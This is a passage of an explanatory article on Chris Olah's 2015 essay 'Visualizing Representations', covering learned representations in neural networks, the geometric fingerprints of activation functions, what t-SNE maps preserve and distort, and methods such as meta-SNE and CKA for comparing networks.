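# Chris Olah's "Visualizing Representations" (2015) and the use of neural networks to help people understand data

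## The 2015 post and the idea of a learned representation

The machine-learning researcher Chris Olah published the essay *Visualizing Representations*, subtitled "Deep Learning and Human Beings", on a personal blog on 16 January 2015. A neural network is a program that people train on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. By 2015 deep learning had overtaken older methods in image and speech recognition, but researchers still found it hard to tell what a trained network was doing. Olah proposed drawing the data as they appear at each stage inside the network, and argued that such drawings would help people understand both the data and the network. Researchers now call the effort to explain what happens inside trained networks interpretability. Olah later worked on Circuits, an interpretability programme to identify the individual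 parts of a network that carry out a computation.

Olah did most of the work on the post as an intern in Google's deep learning research group, hosted by Jeff Dean, and several of the networks in the post came from that group. The post built on two earlier ones. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (April 2014) supplied its opening example. *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), which Olah wrote in October during the same internship, reviewed the standard ways of drawing data with hundreds of coordinates and ended with a plan to apply them to text and then to networks themselves.

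Olah wrote that using dimensionality reduction on representations had already become fairly common, and cited the maps in Andrej Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* as an example. Karpathy took 50,000 ImageNet photographs, recorded the 4,096 numbers that a layer near the end of an image-recognition network produced for each one, and arranged the photographs on a plane so that those with similar numbers lay close together. Olah described the post's contribution as taking the idea "really seriously and seeing where it goes".

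### Two curves and a hidden layer

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function:

$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $h$ is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to bring the final output closer to the right answer. In the *Nature* review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs and note that a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them.

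Olah's first example needs only a handful of neurons. The data are two curves on a plane, and the network has to tell which curve a given point came from. Without a hidden layer, the network can only divide the plane with a straight line, and every straight line leaves some points on the wrong side. A hidden layer of two neurons gives each point a second pair of coordinates, the activations of those neurons. When the points are plotted at these coordinates, the curves have changed shape enough for a straight line to pass between them, and the output neuron draws that line. LeCun and colleagues reprinted Olah's picture in the first figure of their review, with a grid over the plane that shows how the hidden layer distorts the space.

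Olah calls the version of the data at each layer a representation. It consists of the layer's activation vectors (lists of numbers), one for each input, with one coordinate for each neuron. The input layer's representation is the raw data. The hidden layer's representation is learned, because it depends on weights set during training.

*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* breaks the work of a layer into three steps. The weights rotate and stretch the space, the biases shift it, and the activation function then squashes every coordinate separately. All the bending happens in the squashing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the short proof that nothing else could do it. Take the activation function away, and let the first layer have weights $U$ and biases $p$, and the second weights $V$ and biases $q$. The first layer turns an input $x$ into $Ux + p$, and the second turns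 that into

$$V(Ux + p) + q = VUx + (Vp + q),$$

which is what a single layer with weights $VU$ and biases $Vp + q$ would compute. However many such layers one stacks, the network still draws a straight line.

Olah's 2014 post has a smaller example that can be worked by hand. One class lies in the middle of a line, from −1/3 to 1/3, and the other lies at both ends, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. No single point on the line separates the two classes. Suppose one hidden neuron switches on when $x$ passes −1/2 and another when $x$ passes 1/2. If they were perfect switches, they would send the left end to the point (0, 0), the middle to (1, 0) and the right end to (1, 1). A straight line can separate (1, 0) from the other two points.

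The extra neuron mattered there, and the same post shows that adding layers cannot always replace it. In its example, one class fills a disc and the other fills a ring around it. A layer of two tanh neurons (tanh is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1) can stretch the plane but cannot cut or fold it, so the ring still surrounds the disc. If the weights flatten the plane onto a line, points from the two classes overlap. Olah's network with two hidden neurons got stuck at about 80% accuracy, and adding a third made the problem trivial.

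Ren and Lim's *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) turned this kind of argument into a theorem about two interlocking rings in three-dimensional space. No network with three neurons per layer can separate the rings, at any depth, if its activation function never switches between rising and falling, as is true of most classic ones. Adding a fourth neuron to a layer or letting a layer fold space, as the skip connections in many modern networks do, makes separation possible. Real networks have far more than three neurons per layer, so "a hidden layer bends the space" is still a fair summary of what they do, though part of the untangling comes from the extra dimensions.

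### From two neurons to a hundred

One can plot the representation in a two-neuron layer directly, but Olah's next example has too many dimensions for that. He trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between zero and one, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. The network has one hidden layer of a hundred neurons, which is tiny by the standards of the field but still gives a representation with a hundred coordinates. Plotting the neurons two at a time would take 4,950 pictures. Olah had already tried that approach on the raw pixels in *Visualizing MNIST* and found that what little he learned from it felt a lot like luck.

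Dimensionality reduction turns vectors with many coordinates into vectors with few, usually two for a plot. In *Visualizing Representations* Olah used it to draw MNIST twice, once from the pixels and once from the hidden layer, as a graph that connects each image to its nearest neighbours. The ten digits are tangled together in the pixel drawing but much further apart in the hidden-layer drawing. This is the same effect as in the two-curves example, but these spaces have too many dimensions to inspect directly, so the reader has to trust the method that made the drawing.

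The same approach works for language, whose raw data are even harder to plot. A network that takes words as input usually receives each one as a vector as long as the whole vocabulary, with a one in that word's place and zeros everywhere else, so every word is equally far from every other. Training on a language task compresses each vector to a couple of hundred numbers and places words with similar meanings close together. These learned vectors are called word embeddings, and documents and images can be embedded in the same way. Olah plotted word embeddings with t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point near its original neighbours, and found regions for cities, food, body parts and relatives. He also plotted vectors for Wikipedia articles and the sentence vectors of an English-to-French translation network.

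### Geometric fingerprints

For one part of the post, Olah switched to an older method, principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, which is the unit vector $u_1$ that maximizes the variance of $u_1 \cdot x$. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and plots each point by its position along the two. *Visualizing MNIST* describes this as finding the best angle from which to look at a cloud of points. On the raw MNIST pixels, even the best angle only moves ones to the left and zeros to the right, and leaves many of the other digits overlapping. But PCA involves less randomness than the other methods in the post, and because it is a linear projection, it keeps straight edges straight. If the points in a layer form a regular solid, PCA therefore has a good chance of showing it.

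Olah trained an MNIST network with a layer of five sigmoid neurons and plotted that layer with PCA. The plot looked like the shadow of a cube. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any sum $z$ into a number between 0 and 1, so the layer's activations always lie inside a five-dimensional cube. Olah attributes the cube's visibility to the fact that sigmoid neurons mostly give values close to 0 or 1. A point whose five activations are all close to 0 or 1 lies near one of the cube's 32 corners, and if just one activation is in between, the point lies near an edge.

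The sigmoid function does not force values to the extremes. A sum of 0.5 gives 0.62, well inside the cube, while a sum of 5 gives 0.993. The values reach the extremes because training makes the sums large. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) found this in a network that cleans up noisy photographs. Its hidden tanh neurons had become almost binary, although nothing in the training required it, because the weights had grown large and the sums feeding those neurons varied widely. *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* (2018) notes that researchers saw early in the history of neural networks that units often cluster around their extreme values after training. The cube is therefore typical of trained sigmoid layers, though a layer with small weights need not show it.

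Olah then tried a layer of ReLU neurons. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The plot looks like spouts shooting out from one point. An input that makes every sum negative lands on the origin, and an input that activates a single neuron lands on that neuron's axis, with no upper limit on its distance from the origin. Olah called such shapes geometric fingerprints of the activation function and noted that they show up much better when a layer has few neurons, because more inputs then land on the origin or an axis. If each neuron were at zero half the time, independently of the others, about 19% of inputs would do so in a five-neuron layer and practically none in a layer of a hundred.

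Olah introduced the five-neuron network as fun to look at and of no practical use. However, later experiments found that the activation function also shapes representations in much larger networks. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) worked out the theory for very wide layers and checked it on MNIST and on small colour photographs. With sigmoid-type neurons, large groups of neurons share the same response to the classes, while with ReLU, a small subset carries the class information. The overlaps between pairs of inputs looked similar in both cases, so a method that compares only distances between points could easily miss the difference.

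Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, also found that tanh layers come to mirror the labels, while ReLU layers keep more of the structure of the inputs. They attribute this to where each function is flat, since inputs that fall on a flat stretch hardly change a neuron's weights. Tanh is flat at both ends, so once a neuron responds strongly to some inputs of a class, those inputs change its weights little further, and its responses within the class even out. ReLU is flat only below zero, so a neuron keeps specializing in the inputs it happened to respond to most at the start. When they capped ReLU at 1, which makes it flat on both sides, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

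*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) provides the cleanest test of cause and effect. Bird trained pairs of small networks to reproduce images, with the two networks in each pair differing only in their activation function. One used ordinary tanh, which squashes each neuron separately. The other used a version that squashes the length of the whole vector and so treats all directions alike. With ordinary tanh, the points gathered into narrow beams, many of them along the neurons' axes. With the other version, they mostly stayed spread out. The layer Bird examined came before any activation function, so the beams arose through training rather than directly from the squashing. The networks were small, with 18 neurons in that layer, so the result may not hold for large language models.

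Image classifiers do seem to use the corners of the cube. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each activation into its sign and its size. For tanh, the signs identify the nearest corner; for ReLU, they record which neurons are on. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, a simple classifier that compared images only by the signs in the last hidden layer was about as accurate as the full network. Flipping a fifth of the signs throughout a network reduced its accuracy to chance. Replacing every size with a random number, while keeping all the signs at their original values, left one common design at 93–95% accuracy, though plainer ReLU networks lost about 36 percentage points. The signs alone were not enough in narrow or shallow networks, so the finding does not apply to Olah's five neurons, where the corners are easiest to see.

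### Two black boxes

*Visualizing Representations* addresses two problems that Olah calls black boxes. The first is deep learning itself, because people can train a network and still not know what it does inside. Olah addresses this with the plots of representations, the fingerprints, and a map on which every point is a whole network's representation. The second is any particular tool built with deep learning, because a person may get good results from it without understanding the material it works on any better. Olah thought this problem was harder in some ways because the tools are so diverse, but that it had a common cause, which is that people cannot think in hundreds of dimensions. The post proposes showing people the network's representation instead of the raw data.

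Olah connects these problems with an explicit claim that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on." In a footnote, Olah supports the claim with the example of support vector machines, an older and mathematically simpler kind of classifier that people sometimes recommend because they can understand it. Olah writes that people understand support vector machines but do not understand how to recognize objects by sight. If a support vector machine could recognize objects, people would understand how to do that too, so Olah concludes that neither it nor any other model that people really understand can do so. Olah does not offer this argument as a proof but is "pretty serious" about the view.

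## What a two-dimensional map of a representation shows and distorts

Olah's proposal to show people a network's representation depends on the method that reduces it to two dimensions. *Visualizing Representations* maps words, articles and sentences using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008).

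### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE takes $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and looks for positions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on a plane that keep neighbours together. It begins by turning the distances between the vectors into probabilities. A Gaussian (a bell curve) of width $\sigma_i$ sits on each point $i$, and every other point $j$ gets a share that falls with its distance $d_{ij}$ from $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

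The user controls the widths through the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count for each point. The program searches for the $\sigma_i$ at which $2^{H_i}$ equals the perplexity, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the shares. A point with 30 equally similar neighbours and no others would have a perplexity of 30, and typical settings run from 5 to 50. Points in sparse regions get wider Gaussians than points in dense regions, which removes much of the difference in density before t-SNE places any points on the map.

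The share that $i$ gives $j$ can differ from the share that $j$ gives $i$. t-SNE averages them into a single number for the pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, and these numbers add up to 1 over the whole dataset. For the positions on the map it uses a different curve, in which $r_{ij}$ is the distance between $y_i$ and $y_j$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1/(1+r_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{k \neq l} 1/(1+r_{kl}^2)}$$

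This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, and its tail is much heavier than a Gaussian's. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. An older version of the method used a Gaussian on the map too, and the weak pulls of many moderately distant points crowded everything into the middle. The heavy tail lets such points sit much further apart. For a pair to have a hundredth of the similarity of two coinciding points, they must be 2.1 units apart under the older method's curve, $e^{-r^2}$, and about 10 units apart under t-SNE's. The wide gaps between clusters on a typical t-SNE map therefore come partly from the choice of curve.

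Finally, t-SNE moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, which it measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

If two true neighbours have $p = 0.1$ but the map puts them too far apart, at $q = 0.01$, they add $0.1 \times \ln 10 = 0.23$ to the cost function. Two dissimilar points with $p = 0.01$ that the map puts too close, at $q = 0.1$, add $0.01 \times \ln 0.1 = -0.023$. The second error still raises the total, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and a larger $q$ for one pair leaves less for the others. If the map keeps all the other pairs in the right proportions, the total is 0.14 for the separated neighbours and 0.07 for the dissimilar points.

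With these numbers, the penalty for placing similar vectors far apart on the map is twice the penalty for placing dissimilar vectors close together. People who look at a map usually need more protection against the second error, because they infer that vectors are similar when their points are side by side.

The program starts from a small random cloud of points and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the mismatch between the $p$ and $q$ values. Two points attract each other when their $p$ is larger than their $q$ and repel each other when it is smaller. The process can settle in many arrangements, so two runs on the same data may give different maps.

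### The word map and the translation map

Olah coloured the words on the word map by category and found clusters ranging from broad ones for regions and people to small ones for body parts and units of distance. t-SNE doesn't use the categories when it places the points, so the match between colour and position is evidence that the network had grouped words by meaning. Olah chose which categories to highlight, which weakens that evidence a little, but the interactive version let readers try many others.

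The word vectors came from a network built mainly to produce good vectors. Olah thought such examples did little to validate his approach, so he turned to a network that did a job people cared about, the English-to-French translator that Sutskever and colleagues published in 2014. It uses two recurrent networks, which process sentences one word at a time. The first reads the English sentence and ends with a single vector, and the second produces the French sentence from that vector. Olah collected the vectors for many sentences, each taken just after the network had read the end-of-sentence symbol, and mapped them with t-SNE.

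Sentences clustered on the map mainly by their first word, which Olah called "fairly surprising to us". Within the cluster of sentences that open with a quotation mark, those that continue with "I" and those that continue with "We" formed their own groups. Sentences starting with "This" mixed with those starting with "That".

Olah suggested two possible reasons. He recorded the vector when the network was about to produce the first French word, so the vector may have emphasized the information needed for that word. Alternatively, the first word may be much harder to translate than the rest, because for every later word the network also receives the previous word of its translation. Olah didn't test either explanation. The vector must still contain information about the later words, since the second network has to translate the whole sentence from it.

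Olah drew two rules for such plots from these maps, though he noted that he had only three months' experience of making them. A reader must be able to inspect individual points and get a view of the whole. He illustrated the rules with a cluster of male names on the word map. Without a way to see which word each point stands for, the plot is "essentially useless", because position alone doesn't explain a point. Labels that appear under the cursor let the reader check any point, but the reader would have to hover over hundreds to find the body parts, so the map also needs colours or some other overview. Van der Maaten and Hinton had satisfied both rules in print by drawing each MNIST digit at its place on the map. This works for small images but not for phrases, which take up too much space.

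Olah also warned against reading a t-SNE plot like an ordinary chart. He thought the only really meaningful information in it was which points are close together. The axes have no real meaning, and the units have little.

### What mathematicians have proved about clusters

The early theorems about t-SNE were encouraging. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that early exaggeration, an opening phase in which the program multiplies the attractive forces between points, pulls each well-separated cluster together. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) pointed out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that this result still allows all the clusters to land on top of one another. They proved that clusters that are round and far enough apart in the data also end up apart on the map.

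These guarantees have limits. The proofs allow the multiplier to grow in proportion to the number of points, but Li and Mossel (2026) note in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the usual value is 12. The proofs also describe the map at the end of the opening phase, after which the program runs for many more steps. More importantly for a reader, they show that clustered data will produce a map with clusters, whereas someone looking at a map has to infer from its clusters whether the data is clustered.

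Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed how little that reasoning can establish. Their proof rests on a short calculation. Add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance $d_{ij}^2$ in the dataset. Then

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}},$$

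because the factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term and cancels. The probabilities $p$ stay the same, and so does every map that t-SNE could produce from them, at any perplexity.

Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with points in the same cluster 1 unit apart and points in different clusters 3 units apart. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10 and about 10.4. The clusters almost disappear from the data, but the map stays the same. The silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering, compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It is 1 for perfect clusters and 0 when there is no separation, and here it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that essentially any clustered dataset has an "impostor" that produces the same maps but has a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily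 small fraction of the original.

Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so each point in the impostor has the same nearest neighbours as before. The theorem therefore rules out inferring from the map how strongly the data cluster, but it doesn't rule out inferring which points are nearest neighbours.

An exact impostor with $n$ points also needs $n-1$ dimensions. A layer of a hundred neurons can't contain one with thousands of points, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to most maps of representations. But near-impostors occur in ordinary high-dimensional data. When Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, while the t-SNE map looked much the same. This can be an advantage, because independent noise in many coordinates adds nearly the same amount to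 every squared distance, and t-SNE cancels that shared amount.

Maps can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two clusters vanished from the map. In so many dimensions, the original points are all about equally far from one another, but the squared distance from each point to the mean is only about half the squared distance between points. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE's neighbour probabilities for those points shifted towards it.

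They got a milder version of this effect with 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points designed to link articles across topics halved the map's silhouette score. These were deliberate attacks, so they show that this can happen but not how often. However, Yang and colleagues had already found in 2021 that t-SNE failed to show the clusters in several well-clustered real datasets, whichever perplexity they used.

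### Outliers and the inside of a cluster

Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show how extreme an outlier is. They measure extremity as the gap between one point and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). On a t-SNE map with many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however far away the outlier is in the data. In their experiments, it was rarely above 0.2.

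The limit follows from a deliberate choice by van der Maaten and Hinton. If they had computed $p_{ij}$ directly from the distances, an outlier would have had tiny probabilities with every other point, and its position on the map would hardly have affected the cost. Their averaging formula ensures that each point's probabilities total at least $1/2n$, so the outlier's position does affect the cost. But on the map, a point's total falls towards zero as it moves away from the rest, so placing the outlier too far away creates a mismatch that raises the cost. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE and PCA, the linear projection that Olah used for the geometric fingerprints, on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the others, while PCA kept most of them separate.

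To study what happens inside a cluster, Li and Mossel took 1,000 random points on a sphere in 20 dimensions, keeping only points from two caps at opposite ends. t-SNE drew the caps as two separate clusters, as the earlier theorems suggest it would, but the positions within each cluster showed almost nothing about how the points were arranged in the cap. Random points on a sphere in many dimensions are nearly equidistant. When points are exactly equidistant, all their $p$ values are equal, and more than three points on a plane can only have equal $q$ values if they all coincide. Li and Mossel proved that the best map of exactly equidistant points, by t-SNE's measure, puts them all in the same spot. The program doesn't usually go that far at normal settings, but its map still has little real structure to display.

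The most faithful t-SNE map is not always the one with the lowest loss, the quantity t-SNE tries to minimise. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, studied data spread symmetrically around a centre. Assuming two conjectures, they derived infinitely many distinct arrangements at which the loss has zero slope, including some with clusters that the data lack. These arrangements may not all be minima, so the program may not stop at them. But in their numerical examples, as in those of Yang and colleagues, a map with a lower loss sometimes showed the clusters worse.

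### How researchers use the maps

Olah was early to warn that only closeness matters, and others have often repeated the warning. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, found that it has had little effect. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP, a newer method that also concentrates on neighbours, in 31. They counted it as misuse when a paper used a method to study something the method doesn't preserve, such as the distance between clusters, their density, or how separable two classes are. t-SNE was the most often misused method. Of the papers reviewed, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern persisted in papers published after widely read guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019).

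The standard is coarse. Almost none of the papers reported their settings, so it rests mostly on which method a paper used for which task. The field also isn't typical of science. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) covered biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that researchers used PCA and similar linear methods much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. Linear methods aren't safe either, since around half of the uses of PCA in Jeon and colleagues' sample counted as misuse.

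To find out why the misuse continues, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 people who regularly use such methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or nice to look at, often one with well-separated clusters, and four had done so without knowing what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would question anything less familiar. Five said that fellow researchers recommend t-SNE and UMAP, and two said that they follow such advice from advisors or senior colleagues without question. The team also interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction. Five of them blamed the software, since t-SNE and UMAP have polished libraries and the alternatives are harder to find and run. The samples are small, but the hand-tuning is worrying because the theorems show that t-SNE can already make weak clusters look strong, and people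 then choose the maps where the clusters look strongest.

Jeon and colleagues say that t-SNE suits the task of finding outliers, citing a user study in which people found them better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. This conflicts with the fraud experiment, although the two results may be compatible if the outliers in the user study were points between or beside clusters, which a neighbour-based method can separate. Either way, a map on which nothing stands out is not evidence that the data have no outliers.

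### Checking a map against the vectors

Even closeness, the one thing Olah trusted, needs checking. When Li and Mossel mapped random points from a sphere in only five dimensions, t-SNE put many of them next to points that had been far away. Anyone who has the original vectors can test such readings directly:

| Reading of the map | How far to trust it | Check on the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
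| These two points are similar | Often right, but the map can put strangers side by side | List each point's nearest neighbours and count how many are also its neighbours on the map |
| These points form a group | Likely if the group has a shared label and reappears in other runs | Compute the silhouette score of the group |
| There are no groups here | Weak evidence | Run a clustering method, and look for single points that are nearest neighbour to very many others |
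| These groups are far apart, or this one is dense | Don't infer it from the map | Compare average distances within and between the groups |
| There are no outliers | Don't infer it from the map | Compute each point's distance to its nearest neighbours |

Jeon and colleagues recommend choosing the settings by a numerical measure of the property being studied, rather than by eye, and then marking the points that the map places badly. Software exists for both steps.

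Olah's word map does well by these standards. He mainly concluded from it that neighbouring words tend to be related, and he supported this with labels that were not used to place the points. A list of each word's nearest neighbours among the original vectors would settle most remaining doubts.

The translation map supports a narrower conclusion than the one Olah drew. It is good evidence that sentences with similar vectors tend to start with the same word, which one could confirm by counting how many of each sentence's nearest neighbours share its first word. "Dominated" implies that the first word accounts for most of the distance between sentences, but a t-SNE map can look the same when it accounts for only a little. Comparing the average distance between sentences that share a first word with the average between sentences that don't would show which is true. His two explanations can also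 be tested. If the vector emphasizes whichever word comes next, vectors recorded later in the translation should group by later words. If the first word is harder, the translator should give lower probabilities to the correct first French word than to the correct words after it.

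## From comparing whole networks to finding features and circuits

A t-SNE map shows one representation, but every training run produces a new representation, even with the same network design and data. Late in *Visualizing Representations*, Olah drew many representations of MNIST side by side but learned little from them because they were hard to compare. He then made a map in which each point is a whole representation.

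### Mapping networks by their distances

Two networks can do the same job with very different activations. Swapping two neurons changes the activation vectors but not the information the layer carries, and the same is true of rotating or reflecting the whole representation. Olah wanted to ignore such differences and noticed that none of them changes the distance between any two points. Conversely, if two representations have the same distances between all pairs of inputs, one is a shifted, rotated or reflected copy of the other.

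Olah therefore takes a fixed list of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and records how far apart a representation $X$ puts each pair:

$$D_X(i,j) = \lVert X(x_i) - X(x_j) \rVert$$

Flattening this matrix gives one vector per representation. The vector has the same length for every network, however many neurons the layer has, so t-SNE or a similar method can place many networks on one plane. Geoffrey Hinton named the t-SNE version meta-SNE. A list of 1,000 images gives 499,500 distances, but three inputs and two neurons are enough to see how it works:

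| Representation | Activations for inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Distances (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Distance from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 4) | (3, 4, 5) | 0 |
| X rotated by 90° | (0, 0), (0, 3), (−4, 0) | (3, 4, 5) | 0 |
| Z | (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) | (3, 3.16, 1) | 4.09 |
| X doubled | (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 8) | (6, 8, 10) | 7.07 |

The rotated copy coincides with X, as it should. Z puts the third input next to the second, and most of its distance from X comes from that pair. The doubled copy in the last row ends up further from X than Z does, even though doubling X doesn't change which inputs are similar. In a ReLU network, doubling a layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. Width has a similar effect, since duplicating every neuron multiplies every distance by $\sqrt{2}$. So meta-SNE, as Olah described it, can separate networks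 that compute the same function. Dividing each distance vector by its own length would fix both cases. The doubled copy would then coincide with X, and Z would be 0.56 away.

Olah's interactive version let readers point at a representation on the larger map to see its own map of MNIST, and then at a dot on that map to see the digit. He imagined watching a network move across the larger map during training. If it moved towards a cluster of networks known to have trained with too high a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the person training it would know to lower the rate. He didn't test this, and the map has the usual distortions of a two-dimensional plot.

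### Measures that ignore scale

Olah mentioned in a footnote that neuroscientists might use similar techniques, and some already had. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, faced a harder form of the same problem, because nobody knows which part of a brain scan corresponds to which unit of a computer model. Like Olah, they measured how differently each system represented the two stimuli in each pair, then compared the resulting matrices. They also placed the matrices on one map, which is the main step of meta-SNE.

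Their method usually avoids the scale problem. *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, an explanation from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, measures the difference between two response patterns as 1 minus their correlation. Doubling every response doesn't change this measure, but a rotation can.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores both rotation and overall scale. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ now be tables of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's mean. In its simplest form,

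$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example above, X scores 1 against its doubled copy and 0.40 against Z.

To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, but only 22.2% of the time without the division that removes scale, so the weakness in meta-SNE is likely to matter in real networks too.

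CKA is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others, even though the next layer's weights could undo this. Multiplying only the first neuron of X by ten, for example, lowers its CKA with the original to 0.66, though dividing that neuron's outgoing weights by ten would restore the output. CKA doesn't ignore such changes because Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure ignoring every change the next layer's weights could undo would generally give all representations the same score if the layer had at least as many neurons as there are inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out more generally that even exactly matching representations need not have a high CKA, because unequal scaling and duplicated features both affect it.

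Researchers have since used these measures to make maps much like Olah's. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) mapped the pairwise similarity of networks trained on three simple tasks, and on each task the networks clustered by architecture.

### Do networks converge?

Olah hoped that such a map would show whether two models with comparable results do similar things internally. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed an answer, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text.

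*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Earlier work had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score. This favours large models, because wide layers get a higher CKA by chance when there are few inputs, and deep models offer more pairs of layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining similarity was accidental, and corrected the scores for it.

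The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. When each shared neighbour was weighted by how closely the two models agreed on its distance, the trend weakened as the weighting became stricter.

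The neighbour result depends on how many neighbours are compared relative to the size of the dataset. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found that an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. In the larger dataset, the image model can match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

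Whether distances converge is less settled. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's own features, without comparing models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign.

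Meta-SNE therefore compares networks on the property where their agreement is most doubtful. Olah had suggested a variation that transforms the distances to give more weight to the contrast between close and distant points. This would help by focusing the comparison more on neighbours, where the evidence for convergence is stronger.

### Activation atlases

Meta-SNE shows how similar networks are, but not what any of them has learned. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, including Olah, tried to show what a single network, InceptionV1, had learned. InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet image-classification contest, applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, so each patch has its own activation vector.

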